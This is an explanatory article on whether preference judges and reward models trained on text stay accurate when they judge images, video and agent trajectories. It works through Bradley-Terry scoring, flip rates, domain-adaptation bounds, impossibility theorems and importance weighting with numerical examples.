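# When Preference Judgments Learned from Text Stay Accurate on Images, Video and Actions

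## What does it mean for a judgment to carry over from text to another medium?

Developers of AI systems often use one model, called a *judge*, to grade the output of another. A judge picks the better of two outputs or decides whether a single output is good enough. Judges learn mostly from records of human choices, and most of those records concern text, typically two written answers to the same question with a note of which one a person preferred. A *text-trained judge* is one whose preference training used only text, even if the underlying model can also take in images or sound. Developers can then use it to judge photographs, generated video, speech, or the recorded actions of a robot or software agent. Whether its judgments stay accurate there is partly a question of measurement and partly one of statistical theory.

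### Preference pairs and the judges that learn from them

Most useful work, unlike a game, has no built-in score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a *reward model* on user feedback to score each output, then training an agent to earn high scores. The proposal assumes that people usually find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The paper also acknowledges that machine learning models generally perform poorly outside their training distribution. For a reward model trained only on text, photographs are far outside that distribution.

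The usual training material is the *preference pair*: one prompt, two outputs, and a label for the output that a person chose. To turn pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, the probability that people prefer output A to output B depends only on the difference between the scores r:

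P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82, that a person prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This penalty is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if they picked B, in which case the training step lowers A's score and raises B's. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. If switching from text to photographs raises every score by the same amount, the model therefore still ranks pairs of photographs as well as before, but a fixed pass mark set on text no longer works.

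*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the higher score to the output that people prefer. Chance is 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so 2.0 against 0.5 counts the same as 2.0 against 1.9. The result also depends on how ties are handled. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.68% for its own judge with ties excluded and 65.36% with ties included.

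A Bradley-Terry score also summarizes preferences only within the range of the sampled data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as an approximation to a messier feedback process, and the score as standing for whatever the annotators responded to in that data. The recorded preferences do not determine the score outside that range, so even a million comparisons between essays would not establish what score a blurred photograph should get.

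*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique and then derive a score from it. A general-purpose chatbot can do a similar job with only a prompt that explains how to compare two answers. Jin and colleagues built one judge that outputs only a score, using all their data, and another that writes a critique, using only 3% of it. In principle, a judge that writes can carry its judgments over to images by describing a picture in words and then reasoning about the description, which a judge that outputs only a score cannot do.

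A text-trained judge can accept a picture because it is built on a multimodal model. An encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into a form that the language model takes as input, and the language model produces the judgment. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on text preferences with the encoder and projector frozen, since text carries no training signal for either. This kind of training changes how the judge weighs the information it gets from the encoder, but doesn't improve that information.

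### Three jobs that need different evidence

"Judging images" can mean at least two jobs, and papers on multimodal judges often add judging actions to the same heading.

In *image understanding*, the outputs are still text. The judge receives a photograph, a question about it and two written answers. In an example from the MSRL paper, the question is about a kayaker's clothing and one possible answer is "Yellow". Much of what the judge learned from text still applies, such as how to tell whether an answer is relevant and clear. But the correct answer depends on the picture, and no text pair required the judge to look at one. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) found that the judges it tested failed more on perception than on reasoning: GPT-4o-mini erred on 67.9% of items about whether an object was present, compared with an average error of 41.8% on reasoning items. More recent evidence is more encouraging.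 *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) could rule out a judge that ignored the image in 27 of 36 test settings, although some verdicts stayed the same after an edit that should have reversed them.

In *image or video generation*, the request is in words and the outputs are visual. The judge compares two pictures for how well they match the request and for how they look: whether a hand has five fingers, whether the shadows fall the right way. Most of this has no counterpart in an essay. Video adds motion and the order of events. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) isolated order by cutting generated clips into six segments and shuffling them, which kept every frame and changed only the sequence. Human raters picked the original every time. The best of nine reward models picked it 60.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1, working from eight sampled frames, 58.9%. The reward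 models had been trained on visual preferences, so their scores give a reference point for the text-trained judge. Even training in or near the medium did not make judges reliable on frame order.

Judging *actions* means reading a trajectory, which *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the interleaved record of an agent's actions, the states of its environment and its reasoning. The judge has to decide whether the environment reached the goal, and the agent's closing statement is weak evidence of that. *AgentHorizon* (2026) lists what settles success in a computer task: the address of the final web page, a record in a database or the contents of a file. In a robot task, success depends on the physical result. One instruction in *RoboReward* (2026) was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The last frame shows the monkey in the air above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER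 1.5 scored the run 5 out of 5.

Judging a trajectory also involves more than one question. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates how well the agent executed the task from whether the user's goal was achieved, because an agent may do everything right and still fail to achieve the goal if a website is blocked. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) scores success, side effects and repetition separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct about 69% of the time when it reported success and about 14% of the time when it reported a side effect. The second figure is low partly because side effects were rare in those runs, but a single accuracy figure for actions would have hidden the problem.

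### Accuracy and consistency

Saying that judgments "carry over" can mean that they are accurate in the new medium or that they are consistent across media. *Accuracy* is how often the judge agrees with the people whose preferences matter in the new medium, such as viewers of images or listeners to speech. *Consistency* is how often its verdict matches the one it gave on the text version. To measure consistency, researchers use *matched items*, which present the same content in both media, and calculate the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the verdict changes. Consistency is much easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require human labels.

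It is also easy to mistake for accuracy. Take four pairs of hotel rooms, each presented once as two written descriptions and once as two photographs. People who look at the photographs agree with people who read the descriptions on pairs 1 and 3 and disagree with them on pairs 2 and 4. Two judges, K and L, give these verdicts:

| Pair | People reading | People looking | K on text | K on photos | L on text | L on photos |
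|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | A | B | B | B | A |

Judges K and L both agree with people on every pair presented as text, so no text-only test could tell them apart. When the same pairs are shown as photographs, K keeps all its verdicts and agrees with people half the time, which is no better than chance. L changes its verdict on half the pairs and agrees with people on every one.

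On matched items a simple inequality connects these quantities. A judge can be wrong about a photograph only if it was wrong about the text, or its verdict flipped, or people's verdict flipped. So:

error on photographs ≤ error on text + judge's flip rate + people's flip rate

For K the right-hand side is 0 + 0 + 50%, which is exactly K's error. A low flip rate is reassuring to the extent that people's own verdicts stay the same when the medium changes. Where people think the medium should make no difference, any flip involves an error, because a judge that gives opposite verdicts on a written moral dilemma and a picture of it must be wrong about at least one of them.

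### What shifts when the medium shifts

The *source* is the distribution of items the judge was trained on, and the *target* is the distribution it now faces. The joint distribution of inputs x and correct labels y can be written as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y), and *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) classifies differences between source and target by which factor changes.

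Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right verdict for a given input does not. Suppose a judge has learned from text to prefer "three chairs" to "four chairs" when a description mentions three. If the input is instead a photograph of the three chairs, with one half hidden behind a table, "three chairs" is still the better answer.

*Label shift*, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, changes the share of good and bad items but not what good or bad items look like. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If half the answers on text are good, about 82% of the answers it passes are good. The model that answers questions about images makes more mistakes, so only a fifth of its answers are good. With the same error rates, only about 53% of the answers the judge passes are now good. This shift matters for verdicts on single items. In pairwise comparison, the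 better output appears first or second at random, so each position holds the better output half the time in any medium.

*Concept shift* is a change in the right verdict on the same content. For example, readers of a first-aid guide may prefer the more detailed description of a wound, while people looking at photographs of the same wounds prefer the less graphic one. An evaluation rule can also change the verdict. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any answer, even a correct one, that the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment. A judge of plain text would normally reward a correct answer. Kouw and Loog point out that no method can adapt to concept shift without labels from the target domain, because estimating how verdicts depend on inputs requires inputs paired with their verdicts.

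These definitions don't directly fit a change of medium, because sentences and pixels don't share an input space. Kouw and Loog use *domain adaptation* only when source and target share one input space, and *transfer learning* for the wider case in which even the kind of input may differ. The definitions start to apply once a model maps both media into the same set of vectors, and whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift then depends partly on that mapping. If the vectors drop the detail that decides the verdict, two different photographs become one input, and the right verdict for that input can change although no person has changed their mind. Real moves between media usually combine several shifts. Kouw and Loog warn that learning in the general case is often impossible unless the two domains are related in a way that a method can exploit, such as a single predictor that does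 well on both.

### Captions as a halfway house

Moving a judge from essays to photographs changes both its task and its medium. The new task is to check an answer against a scene, which can be described in text or shown in a picture. *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) separates the two changes by training in three stages, first on ordinary text preferences, then on image questions with a written caption in place of the picture, and finally on the pictures themselves. The second stage introduces the new task while staying in text, and the third keeps that task but switches to images. The MSRL paper later used the same order for judges that write out their reasoning.

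The sequence can also separate the accuracy lost to a change of task from the accuracy lost to a change of medium. Suppose a text-trained judge reaches 90% pairwise accuracy on ordinary text, 82% on captioned questions and 65% on the same questions with pictures. It loses 8 points to the task and 17 to the medium, and more text training in the style of the captioned questions could recover at most the 8. In the *RoVRM* experiments, both the text stage and the caption stage helped. When the judge selected the best of eight answers from a model, the selected answers scored 82.0 on the benchmark LLaVA-Bench after the full sequence, 78.0 without the caption stage and 71.3 without the text stage. These scores rate the selected answers, so they are only indirect evidence of the judge's accuracy.

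The separation depends on how complete the captions are. If a caption omits the kayaker's clothing, the question can't be answered, and the drop in accuracy looks like a change of task when the cause is missing information. The method is weaker still for generated images, because "a cat on a sofa" describes a sharp picture and a deformed one equally well. The caption stage also keeps the preference label that came with the picture. This assumes that people reading the caption would have chosen the same way, so the method can't detect concept shift between caption and picture.

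### Why developers want text to do the work

Text preference data is abundant. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million text pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Language models did most of the checking, guided by a smaller set that people had verified. Of the other cases, image generation has the most data. According to *HPSv3* (2025), the earlier HPDv2 collection contains 798,000 human choices, and its successor, HPDv3, contains 1.17 million comparisons. But image preferences go out of date as generators improve. *Linear-DPO* (2026) kept only 210,008 of the HPDv3 comparisons because so many of the rest involved outdated models.

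Preference datasets get smaller quickly beyond still images. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) collected 84,597 pairs of generated videos. For video with sound, *VA-Judger* (2026) relies on VAPref-10K and 4,390 easier pairs for a warm start. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) built a set of 35,000 preferences and then added 210,000 image-text pairs, so it already relied partly on data from another medium. Labelling computer use takes even more work. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours on 1,019 labelled trajectories, or about 47 minutes for each one in the final benchmark.

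Researchers can address this scarcity by borrowing preference data from text or by generating data in the target medium. *RoVRM* takes the first approach, on the premise that "human preferences are well-captured by text" and can transfer. Li and colleagues took the second, making 160,000 training pairs without human labels by altering video clips in known ways. A judge trained on these pairs beat one trained on a larger human-labelled set by 3.8 points on the VBench-2.0 benchmark. This method works when a deliberate defect determines in advance which clip is better, but it can't label pairs where both clips are sound and people simply like one more.

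## What does domain adaptation theory guarantee?

Domain adaptation theory sets an upper limit on a model's error in a new domain with no labelled data. Its best-known result, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), is that this error is at most the sum of three quantities: the model's error in the domain it was trained on, a measure of how differently the candidate models can behave in the two domains, and the lowest combined error that any one candidate could reach on both. When a judge trained on text is applied to images, developers can measure the first quantity on labelled text and estimate the second from unlabelled text and images. The third depends on what people think of the images, so without image labels developers have to assume that it is small.

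Kouw and Loog give a standard result from ordinary learning theory that limits the gap between a model's error on a labelled sample and its error on new data. With 1,000 candidate judges and 10,000 labelled text pairs, the gap is at most about 2.3 percentage points, with 95% probability. But the new data must come from the same distribution as the sample, so the result doesn't apply to photographs if the sample was text.

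### Pairwise verdicts as binary classification

The theorem concerns binary classifiers, and a pairwise judge is one. It takes a prompt and two outputs in a fixed order, and returns 1 if it prefers the first output and 0 if it prefers the second. The error rate in the theorem is therefore 1 minus pairwise accuracy.

The theorem also allows labels between 0 and 1 for pairs on which people disagree, but such labels can make the bound useless. Suppose raters split 80 to 20 on every pair in both media. A judge that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.2 on text, and the lowest combined error is 0.4. The bound is then at least 0.6, even if the two media don't differ. The examples below avoid this problem by scoring judges against the majority verdict.

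### The bound, step by step

Let H be the class of judges that training could produce, for example every setting of a final layer on top of a frozen encoder. Let e_S(h) and e_T(h) be the error rates of a judge h on the source and target domains. Let D_S(h, h′) and D_T(h, h′) be the shares of source and target pairs on which two judges h and h′ disagree. Measuring this disagreement requires no human labels.

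The *HΔH-divergence*, d, is twice the largest change in disagreement that any two judges in the class show between the domains:

d = 2 × max |D_S(h, h′) − D_T(h, h′)|

The divergence d ranges from 0 to 2. If two judges disagree on 5% of text pairs and 35% of image pairs, d is at least 0.6.

The *joint error*, λ, is the smallest value of e_S + e_T that a single judge in the class can reach. Call the judge that reaches it h*. The proof has three steps:

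1. If h is wrong about an image pair, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two judges disagree. So e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h*) + D_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, two judges' disagreement can grow by at most d/2 between text and images. So D_T(h, h*) ≤ D_S(h, h*) + d/2.
3. If h and h* disagree about a text pair, at least one of them is wrong. So D_S(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

Putting these together gives:

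e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + d/2 + λ

Suppose h errs on 10% of text pairs, and h* errs on 2% of text pairs and 3% of image pairs, so λ is 0.05. The two judges disagree on at most 12% of text pairs. If d is 0.2, they disagree on at most 22% of image pairs. Since h* is wrong on 3% of image pairs, h is wrong on at most 25%.

Ben-David and colleagues chose this divergence over the more familiar L1 or variation distance, which compares the probability of every possible set of inputs. Nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences that don't affect any judge in the class, such as an image format that never changes a verdict.

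The HΔH-divergence can in principle be estimated from samples, but doing so adds a term for sampling error to the guarantee. That term shrinks as the number of unlabelled items grows and increases with the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class is. A linear classifier on 1,600 features has a VC dimension of 1,601, and the formula requires roughly 98 million unlabelled items from each domain to bring its sampling term down to 0.1. Modern judges are far more flexible than that, so in practice people drop this term and use the bound as an estimate.

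### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

A common shortcut is to train a classifier to tell the two domains apart, using equal numbers of text pairs and image pairs, and measure its error e on pairs it hasn't seen. The *proxy distance* is 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 if the classifier is always right and 0 if it can only guess (e = 0.5).

For a judge with 10% error on text and a λ of 0.05, the bound depends on this classifier as follows:

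| Error of the text-or-image classifier | Proxy distance | Bound on image error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 45% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.15 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound in the first row is uninformative. Raw sentences and raw pixels always fall in that row because any competent classifier can tell them apart. The third row requires a shared representation in which the two media are nearly indistinguishable. A coin toss is right about half of all pairs, so a bound is only useful for a pairwise judge if it is below 0.5. Here, that requires the classifier to be wrong more than 32.5% of the time.

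The proxy can underestimate or overestimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues point out that it is a lower bound when the classifier comes from the same class as the judges, because a better classifier might separate the media more cleanly and pairs of judges can differ in more ways than single judges can. A valid guarantee needs an upper bound, which is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers. The 0.25 in the table is therefore an estimate, and the true bound could be higher. If the classifier is instead a powerful separate network, it may detect the medium from features that no judge in the class uses, and the proxy then overstates the divergence.

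### Why both terms are rarely small together

Developers can lower the divergence by choosing a different class of judges or a different representation, but this often raises λ.

Suppose a class contains judges that can apply one rule to text and an unrelated rule to images. Even if people judge the two media differently, some judge in this class can match them on both, so λ can be close to zero. But the class also contains pairs of judges that agree on all text and disagree on all images, so d is 2. Text labels can't distinguish between the judges in such a pair, so they can't identify the judge that matches people on both media.

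If the encoder gives a scene the same vector whether it arrives as a description or a photograph, no judge in the class can detect the medium, and the divergence on matched items is zero. But every judge must then give the same verdict on both versions. If people's verdicts differ between the versions on a share q of the pairs, any judge is wrong about one version of each of those pairs, so λ is at least q. In the earlier hotel room example, readers and viewers disagreed on half the pairs, so λ would be at least 0.5. How often real people's verdicts differ in this way has to be measured, because the theory doesn't predict it.

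In the best case, people's verdicts on the task don't depend on the medium, and the representation removes signs of the medium but keeps every detail that determines the verdict. If the encoder drops one of those details, λ rises even if people are perfectly consistent.

### When perfect alignment leads to total error

Many adaptation methods train the model to represent the source and target similarly. In domain-adversarial training, one network learns a representation, and a second network is trained to predict from it which domain each item came from. The first network is trained both to perform well on the labelled source data and to make the second network fail. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) observe in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that developers often justify this as minimising two of the bound's three terms. The training does not control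 the third term, λ.

Matching the domains isn't enough to make the judge accurate. If the encoder maps every input to the same vector, the domains match perfectly, but the judge can't tell any inputs apart. Measuring source error would reveal this failure, because the judge would also do badly on text. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case that this check can't detect.

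In their example, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ is 0.

If the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no classifier can tell which domain an input came from. But the correct label is now 1 in the upper half for source items and in the lower half for target items. Any label a classifier assigns at a given point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its source and target errors always add up to 1. A classifier with zero source error gets every target item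 wrong.

The bound still holds because λ has gone from 0 to 1, while source error and divergence are both 0. A developer who monitors only those two terms would see ideal numbers. Something similar could happen to a judge in the earlier wounds example, where an encoder that aligns "more detail" in descriptions with "more detail" in photographs would carry over exactly the wrong preference.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a similar example, in which the training objective is at its minimum but the target error is arbitrarily bad. Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples. Zhao and colleagues trained a domain-adversarial network on three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to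 differences in how often each digit occurs in the three collections. Their lower bound on error depends on such differences in label frequency, and it is zero for pairs shown in random order. This cause therefore does not affect a pairwise judge, but the reversal in the constructed example still can.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, cite an earlier measurement of λ, the best joint error. The error was much higher on features from a domain-adversarial network than on features from an ordinary pre-trained image network. Adversarial training had made the domains more alike but had also removed information that the classifier needed.

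### What no algorithm can do without target labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm can succeed in general without both a small divergence and a small λ, even under covariate shift, where only the inputs change. Their results apply to any algorithm that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however much it has of either.

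One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence aren't enough to guarantee accuracy on the target. In its example, points lie along a line at multiples of a tiny step. The odd multiples are the source, all labeled 0, and the even multiples are the target, all labeled 1. The candidate classifiers are thresholds, which output 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point occurs in both domains. The divergence is tiny because any stretch of the line contains nearly the same fraction of the source points as of the target points. Yet a threshold that is right about every source point is wrong about almost every target point, and λ is close to 1. Text and images in a shared representation could likewise lie close together without ever coinciding.

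The proof adds a second possible world in which the target points all have label 0. An algorithm gets the same source labels and the same unlabelled target points in both worlds. The target errors of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two worlds, so in one of them the classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than chance for a pairwise judge.

The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ aren't enough either. The target covers a small region where source examples are rare. In one possible world every target label is 1, and in the other every target label is 0. Each world has a classifier that does well on both domains, because mistakes in the rare region add little to source error. So λ is small in both worlds, but a learner can't tell from the data which classifier to choose. A small λ means that a good judge for both media exists, but training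 on text may not find it.

By the bound above, a small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient for transfer, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. Even if the right answer doesn't depend on the medium for people, a judge that has learned only from text isn't guaranteed to transfer. Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source data can greatly help on one task and do great harm on another that looks the same from the available data.

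Stronger assumptions help only to a degree. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) reports that the total number of samples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even if the hypothesis class contains a perfect classifier for the target. It also identifies settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled target items, and the number of source labels needed returns to the ordinary level. Unlabelled images can therefore help if the assumptions hold.

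A modest number of target labels makes a bigger difference. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a weighted mix of source and target labels. Their result depends on A, the total distance between the domains, which is roughly d/2 + λ. Once the number of target labels exceeds the VC dimension divided by A², the mix that minimises their bound gives the source no weight. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and their value of 0.715 for A, that threshold is about 3,130 labels. For the favourable judge in the table above, A is 0.15, and text would remain useful until developers had about 71,000 labelled image pairs. If the media were fully distinguishable, with A at 1.05, text would stop being useful at about 1,450. These figures come from minimising a loose bound for a linear classifier, so they support only the general trend that the further apart the media are, the sooner a developer should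 train on images alone.

### When the inputs lie in different spaces

All of these results assume a single input space, but raw sentences and photographs don't share one. Researchers call adaptation between different input spaces *heterogeneous* domain adaptation. In an early attempt, *Translated Learning*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2008) wanted to take preferences that users had expressed over text documents and apply them to images.

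Their method links the two spaces with a translator, which gives the probability of a visual feature given a word. Suppose web pages about elephants often contain the word "gray", and images that people associate with "gray" often contain a certain texture. The method then expects that texture in pictures of elephants. More formally, for a category c, it adds up over all words w:

p(visual feature | c) = Σ p(visual feature | w) × p(w | c)

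The first factor comes from the translator and the second from labelled text. If a few labelled images exist, the method adds their feature frequencies with an adjustable weight. To classify a new image, it picks the category whose predicted features are closest to those in the image.

The translator needs data in which text and images occur together. Dai and colleagues list tagged photographs, search results for a query, and web pages with both text and pictures as possible sources, and they used results from a commercial image search engine. They tested the method on 12 tasks such as telling horses from coins. It made fewer errors than either a classifier trained only on the labelled images or one that also used images found by searching for the category names. Its accuracy stayed stable as the number of labelled images fell, while the image-only classifier quickly got worse. This is good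 evidence that knowledge about categories can transfer from text to images, but weaker evidence about preferences, because whether a picture shows a horse doesn't depend on taste or on the medium.

An extension of Zhao and colleagues' example shows why the paired data matter. Their representation subtracted 1 from each target input. Subtracting each target input from 2 instead also spreads the target evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is still perfect. But this mirrored version puts label 1 in the upper half, as in the source, so a classifier with no error on the source also has no error on the target, instead of 100% error under the original alignment. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two alignments, but a single matched pair could. Suppose the target input 1.2 is known to show the same content as the source input −0.2. Only the mirrored version gives both the same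 position, so it is the correct one if people judge matched content alike.

Some later methods do not need matched data. *Transfer Learning across Feature-Rich Heterogeneous Feature Spaces via Feature-Space Remapping (FSR)* (Feuz and Cook, 2015) describes one that requires no data on which features or items occur together. Without matched pairs, a method has to rely on another assumption, for instance that features with similar statistics play similar roles. That may be reasonable for two sets of household sensors, but it would not help in the mirrored example, where both alignments have identical statistics.

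Most current judges get their link between modalities from a shared encoder. If its developers trained it on captioned images, it learned from paired data before any preference training began. Even if a judge built on such an encoder is trained only on text preferences, its ability to handle images depends partly on those captions. The bound applies to the encoder's output vectors, and the divergence and λ are both measured on those vectors.

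### What newer bounds improve

Much of the later work replaces the divergence with a better measure. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced the *discrepancy distance*, which works for losses other than simply right or wrong. For a judge that rates from 1 to 5, this distance can treat a difference between 1 and 5 as more serious than one between 3 and 4.

More recent work uses *f-divergences*, a family of measures based on the ratio between two probability distributions. The best-known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) improves a 2021 framework of this kind. The 2021 theory used an absolute value that could exaggerate the difference between domains, and the accompanying algorithm omitted it. One of the supporting proofs also contained an error. The new measure removes the absolute value,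 which brings the theory closer to the algorithm, and it never exceeds the full f-divergence. It also keeps the judge in question fixed and varies only the judge it is compared with, whereas the HΔH-divergence is computed from the worst pair in the whole class. Algorithms based on the new measure beat the 2021 algorithm on three standard benchmarks.

For the KL version, with errors between 0 and 1, their bound is:

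target error ≤ source error + √(2 × KL discrepancy) + λ

With a source error of 0.10, a discrepancy of 0.005 and a λ of 0.05, the bound is 0.25. Once the discrepancy reaches 0.5, the middle term alone is 1 and the bound is uninformative. If some judge in the class agrees with the deployed judge on all text and disagrees with it on all images, the discrepancy is infinite. So the new measure doesn't help when the class can fully separate the media, though it can give tighter results when the media already overlap.

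λ is still there. In Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, 16 of the 24 entries in a table of learning bounds contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data. Researchers have tried to replace λ with something more convenient. Zhao and colleagues use the rate at which the correct labelling rules for the two domains disagree, taken on whichever domain gives the lower figure. For a judge, this is the share of items on which people's text preferences would give the wrong verdict about images, which is easier to interpret than λ. But their theorem leaves a necessary condition unstated: the class of judges has to contain people's own labelling rule. In the example with odd and even points, that condition fails, and the three terms add up to almost nothing while the target error is almost 1. When the condition does hold, λ is never larger than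 the new term, so the gain is in clarity only.

Park and colleagues halve the weight on the divergence and replace λ with twice the judge's own error on an equal mix of source and target items. If the correct labelling rule is the same in both domains, this new term equals source error plus target error. The bound then includes target error, the quantity it is meant to limit, so it adds no guarantee for a judge without image labels. It can still be useful as a training objective, and they use it as one by substituting the model's own predictions for the missing target labels.

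*Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) also extends the bound, to targets that change in response to the model. In one example, loan applicants learn how a classifier scores them and rearrange their finances. The bound keeps its form, but the target is now the distribution that results from using the classifier. The same situation arises when developers train an image generator to score well with a judge. They can't measure the divergence on the trained generator's images until the training has changed it, and a low divergence measured beforehand may no longer apply.

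### A vacuous bound doesn't predict failure

A bound above 1 is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true of every judge. It is easy to misread as a prediction that the judge will do badly.

Suppose again that judges can apply separate rules to text and images, and that training produces one that applies the same sensible rule to both and errs on 10% of pairs in each medium. The class also contains a judge that gives the same verdicts on text but the opposite verdict on every image pair, so it errs on 90% of image pairs. The theorem has to hold for both judges, and source error and unlabelled data don't distinguish them. So the bound is above 1.1 for a judge whose true error is 0.1. The two judges differ in how likely training is to choose them, given that they fit the text equally well, and the theorem doesn't account for that. The impossibility theorems have the same limit. They show that each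 algorithm fails on some target labelling, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that domain adaptation clearly works in practice.

An experiment by Ben-David and colleagues suggests that a vacuous bound may still be useful for comparing sources of training data. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. When the source was book or DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, so the bound didn't guarantee better accuracy than random guessing. Still, the bound and the measured error followed similar curves as the mix of source and target labels varied. More distant sources also led to higher error, so the distance helped identify the better source even though its value was useless as a prediction of error.

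That result depended on a small λ. People praise and criticize most products in the same words, so one good classifier for all of them probably exists, and the experiment could ignore λ. The experiment also used only text. If a developer compares several encoders for a text-trained judge, the one with the smallest distance between text and images may have discarded the visual detail on which the verdicts depend. That encoder could have the highest error, and the developer would need labelled images to find out.

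## Can reweighting correct for the change of medium?

Reweighting counts some training examples more than others so that the text examples, as a whole, resemble the items the judge will face. It can correct for changes in how often each kind of item occurs, but it can't add a new kind, such as photographs, to a set of text examples. Encoding both media in a shared representation removes this obstacle in principle, but the weights often become too uneven to use. The share of good outputs can also change with the medium, which is a separate problem for pass/fail verdicts. Developers can estimate that share without labels from the new medium, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both media.

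### How importance weighting works

Let loss(x, y) be a judge's penalty on input x when the right verdict is y, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Kouw and Loog start from the average penalty on the target and multiply and divide by the source probability. The result is a weighted average over the source:

target error = Σ p_S(x, y) × [p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y)] × loss(x, y)

The ratio in brackets is the *importance weight*. Under covariate shift, the right verdict for a given input stays the same, so p(y|x) cancels and the weight is p_T(x) / p_S(x). Developers can estimate this ratio from unlabelled items.

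Suppose 90% of the training pairs depend on style and 10% on counting, while the new items are split evenly. A judge errs on 5% of style pairs and 30% of counting pairs, so its error on the training mix is 7.5%. Reweighting gives style pairs a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and counting pairs a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.05 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × 0.30 × 5 = 17.5%, which equals the judge's error on the new mix. Training with the same weights would penalise counting mistakes more heavily.

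Reweighting works only if everything that occurs in the target distribution also occurs in the source. If no training pair involved counting, the weight for counting pairs would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and the data would contain no evidence about how well the judge counts. The right verdict for each input must also stay the same. In the earlier wounds example it changes, so a judge trained on weighted text data would still learn the readers' preference.

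Both conditions can hold within text. As developers train a chatbot to score well with a reward model, the chatbot's answers gradually stop resembling those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) corrects for this by weighting each old preference pair by how much more likely the current chatbot is to write those two answers than the original was. Language models give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so the two chatbots' distributions overlap, and people's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them. Retraining the reward model with these weights required no new labels, and the resulting chatbots beat those from standard training on a summarization task and a chat task.

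### Weights between text and images

Raw text and raw images don't overlap. The weight is undefined for any photograph, because its denominator p_S(x) is 0, and it is 0 for any text example, because p_T(x) is 0. Since all the labelled examples are text, a developer who used these weights would estimate a target error of 0 for every judge, however inaccurate.

If an encoder maps both media to vectors and the two sets of vectors overlap, the weights exist, but they can vary too much to be useful. In an example from Kouw and Loog, the source and target are normal distributions centred on 0, and the source has a variance of 1. If the target's variance exceeds 2, the variance of the weights is infinite. One training example is then likely to get such a large weight that training effectively ignores the rest.

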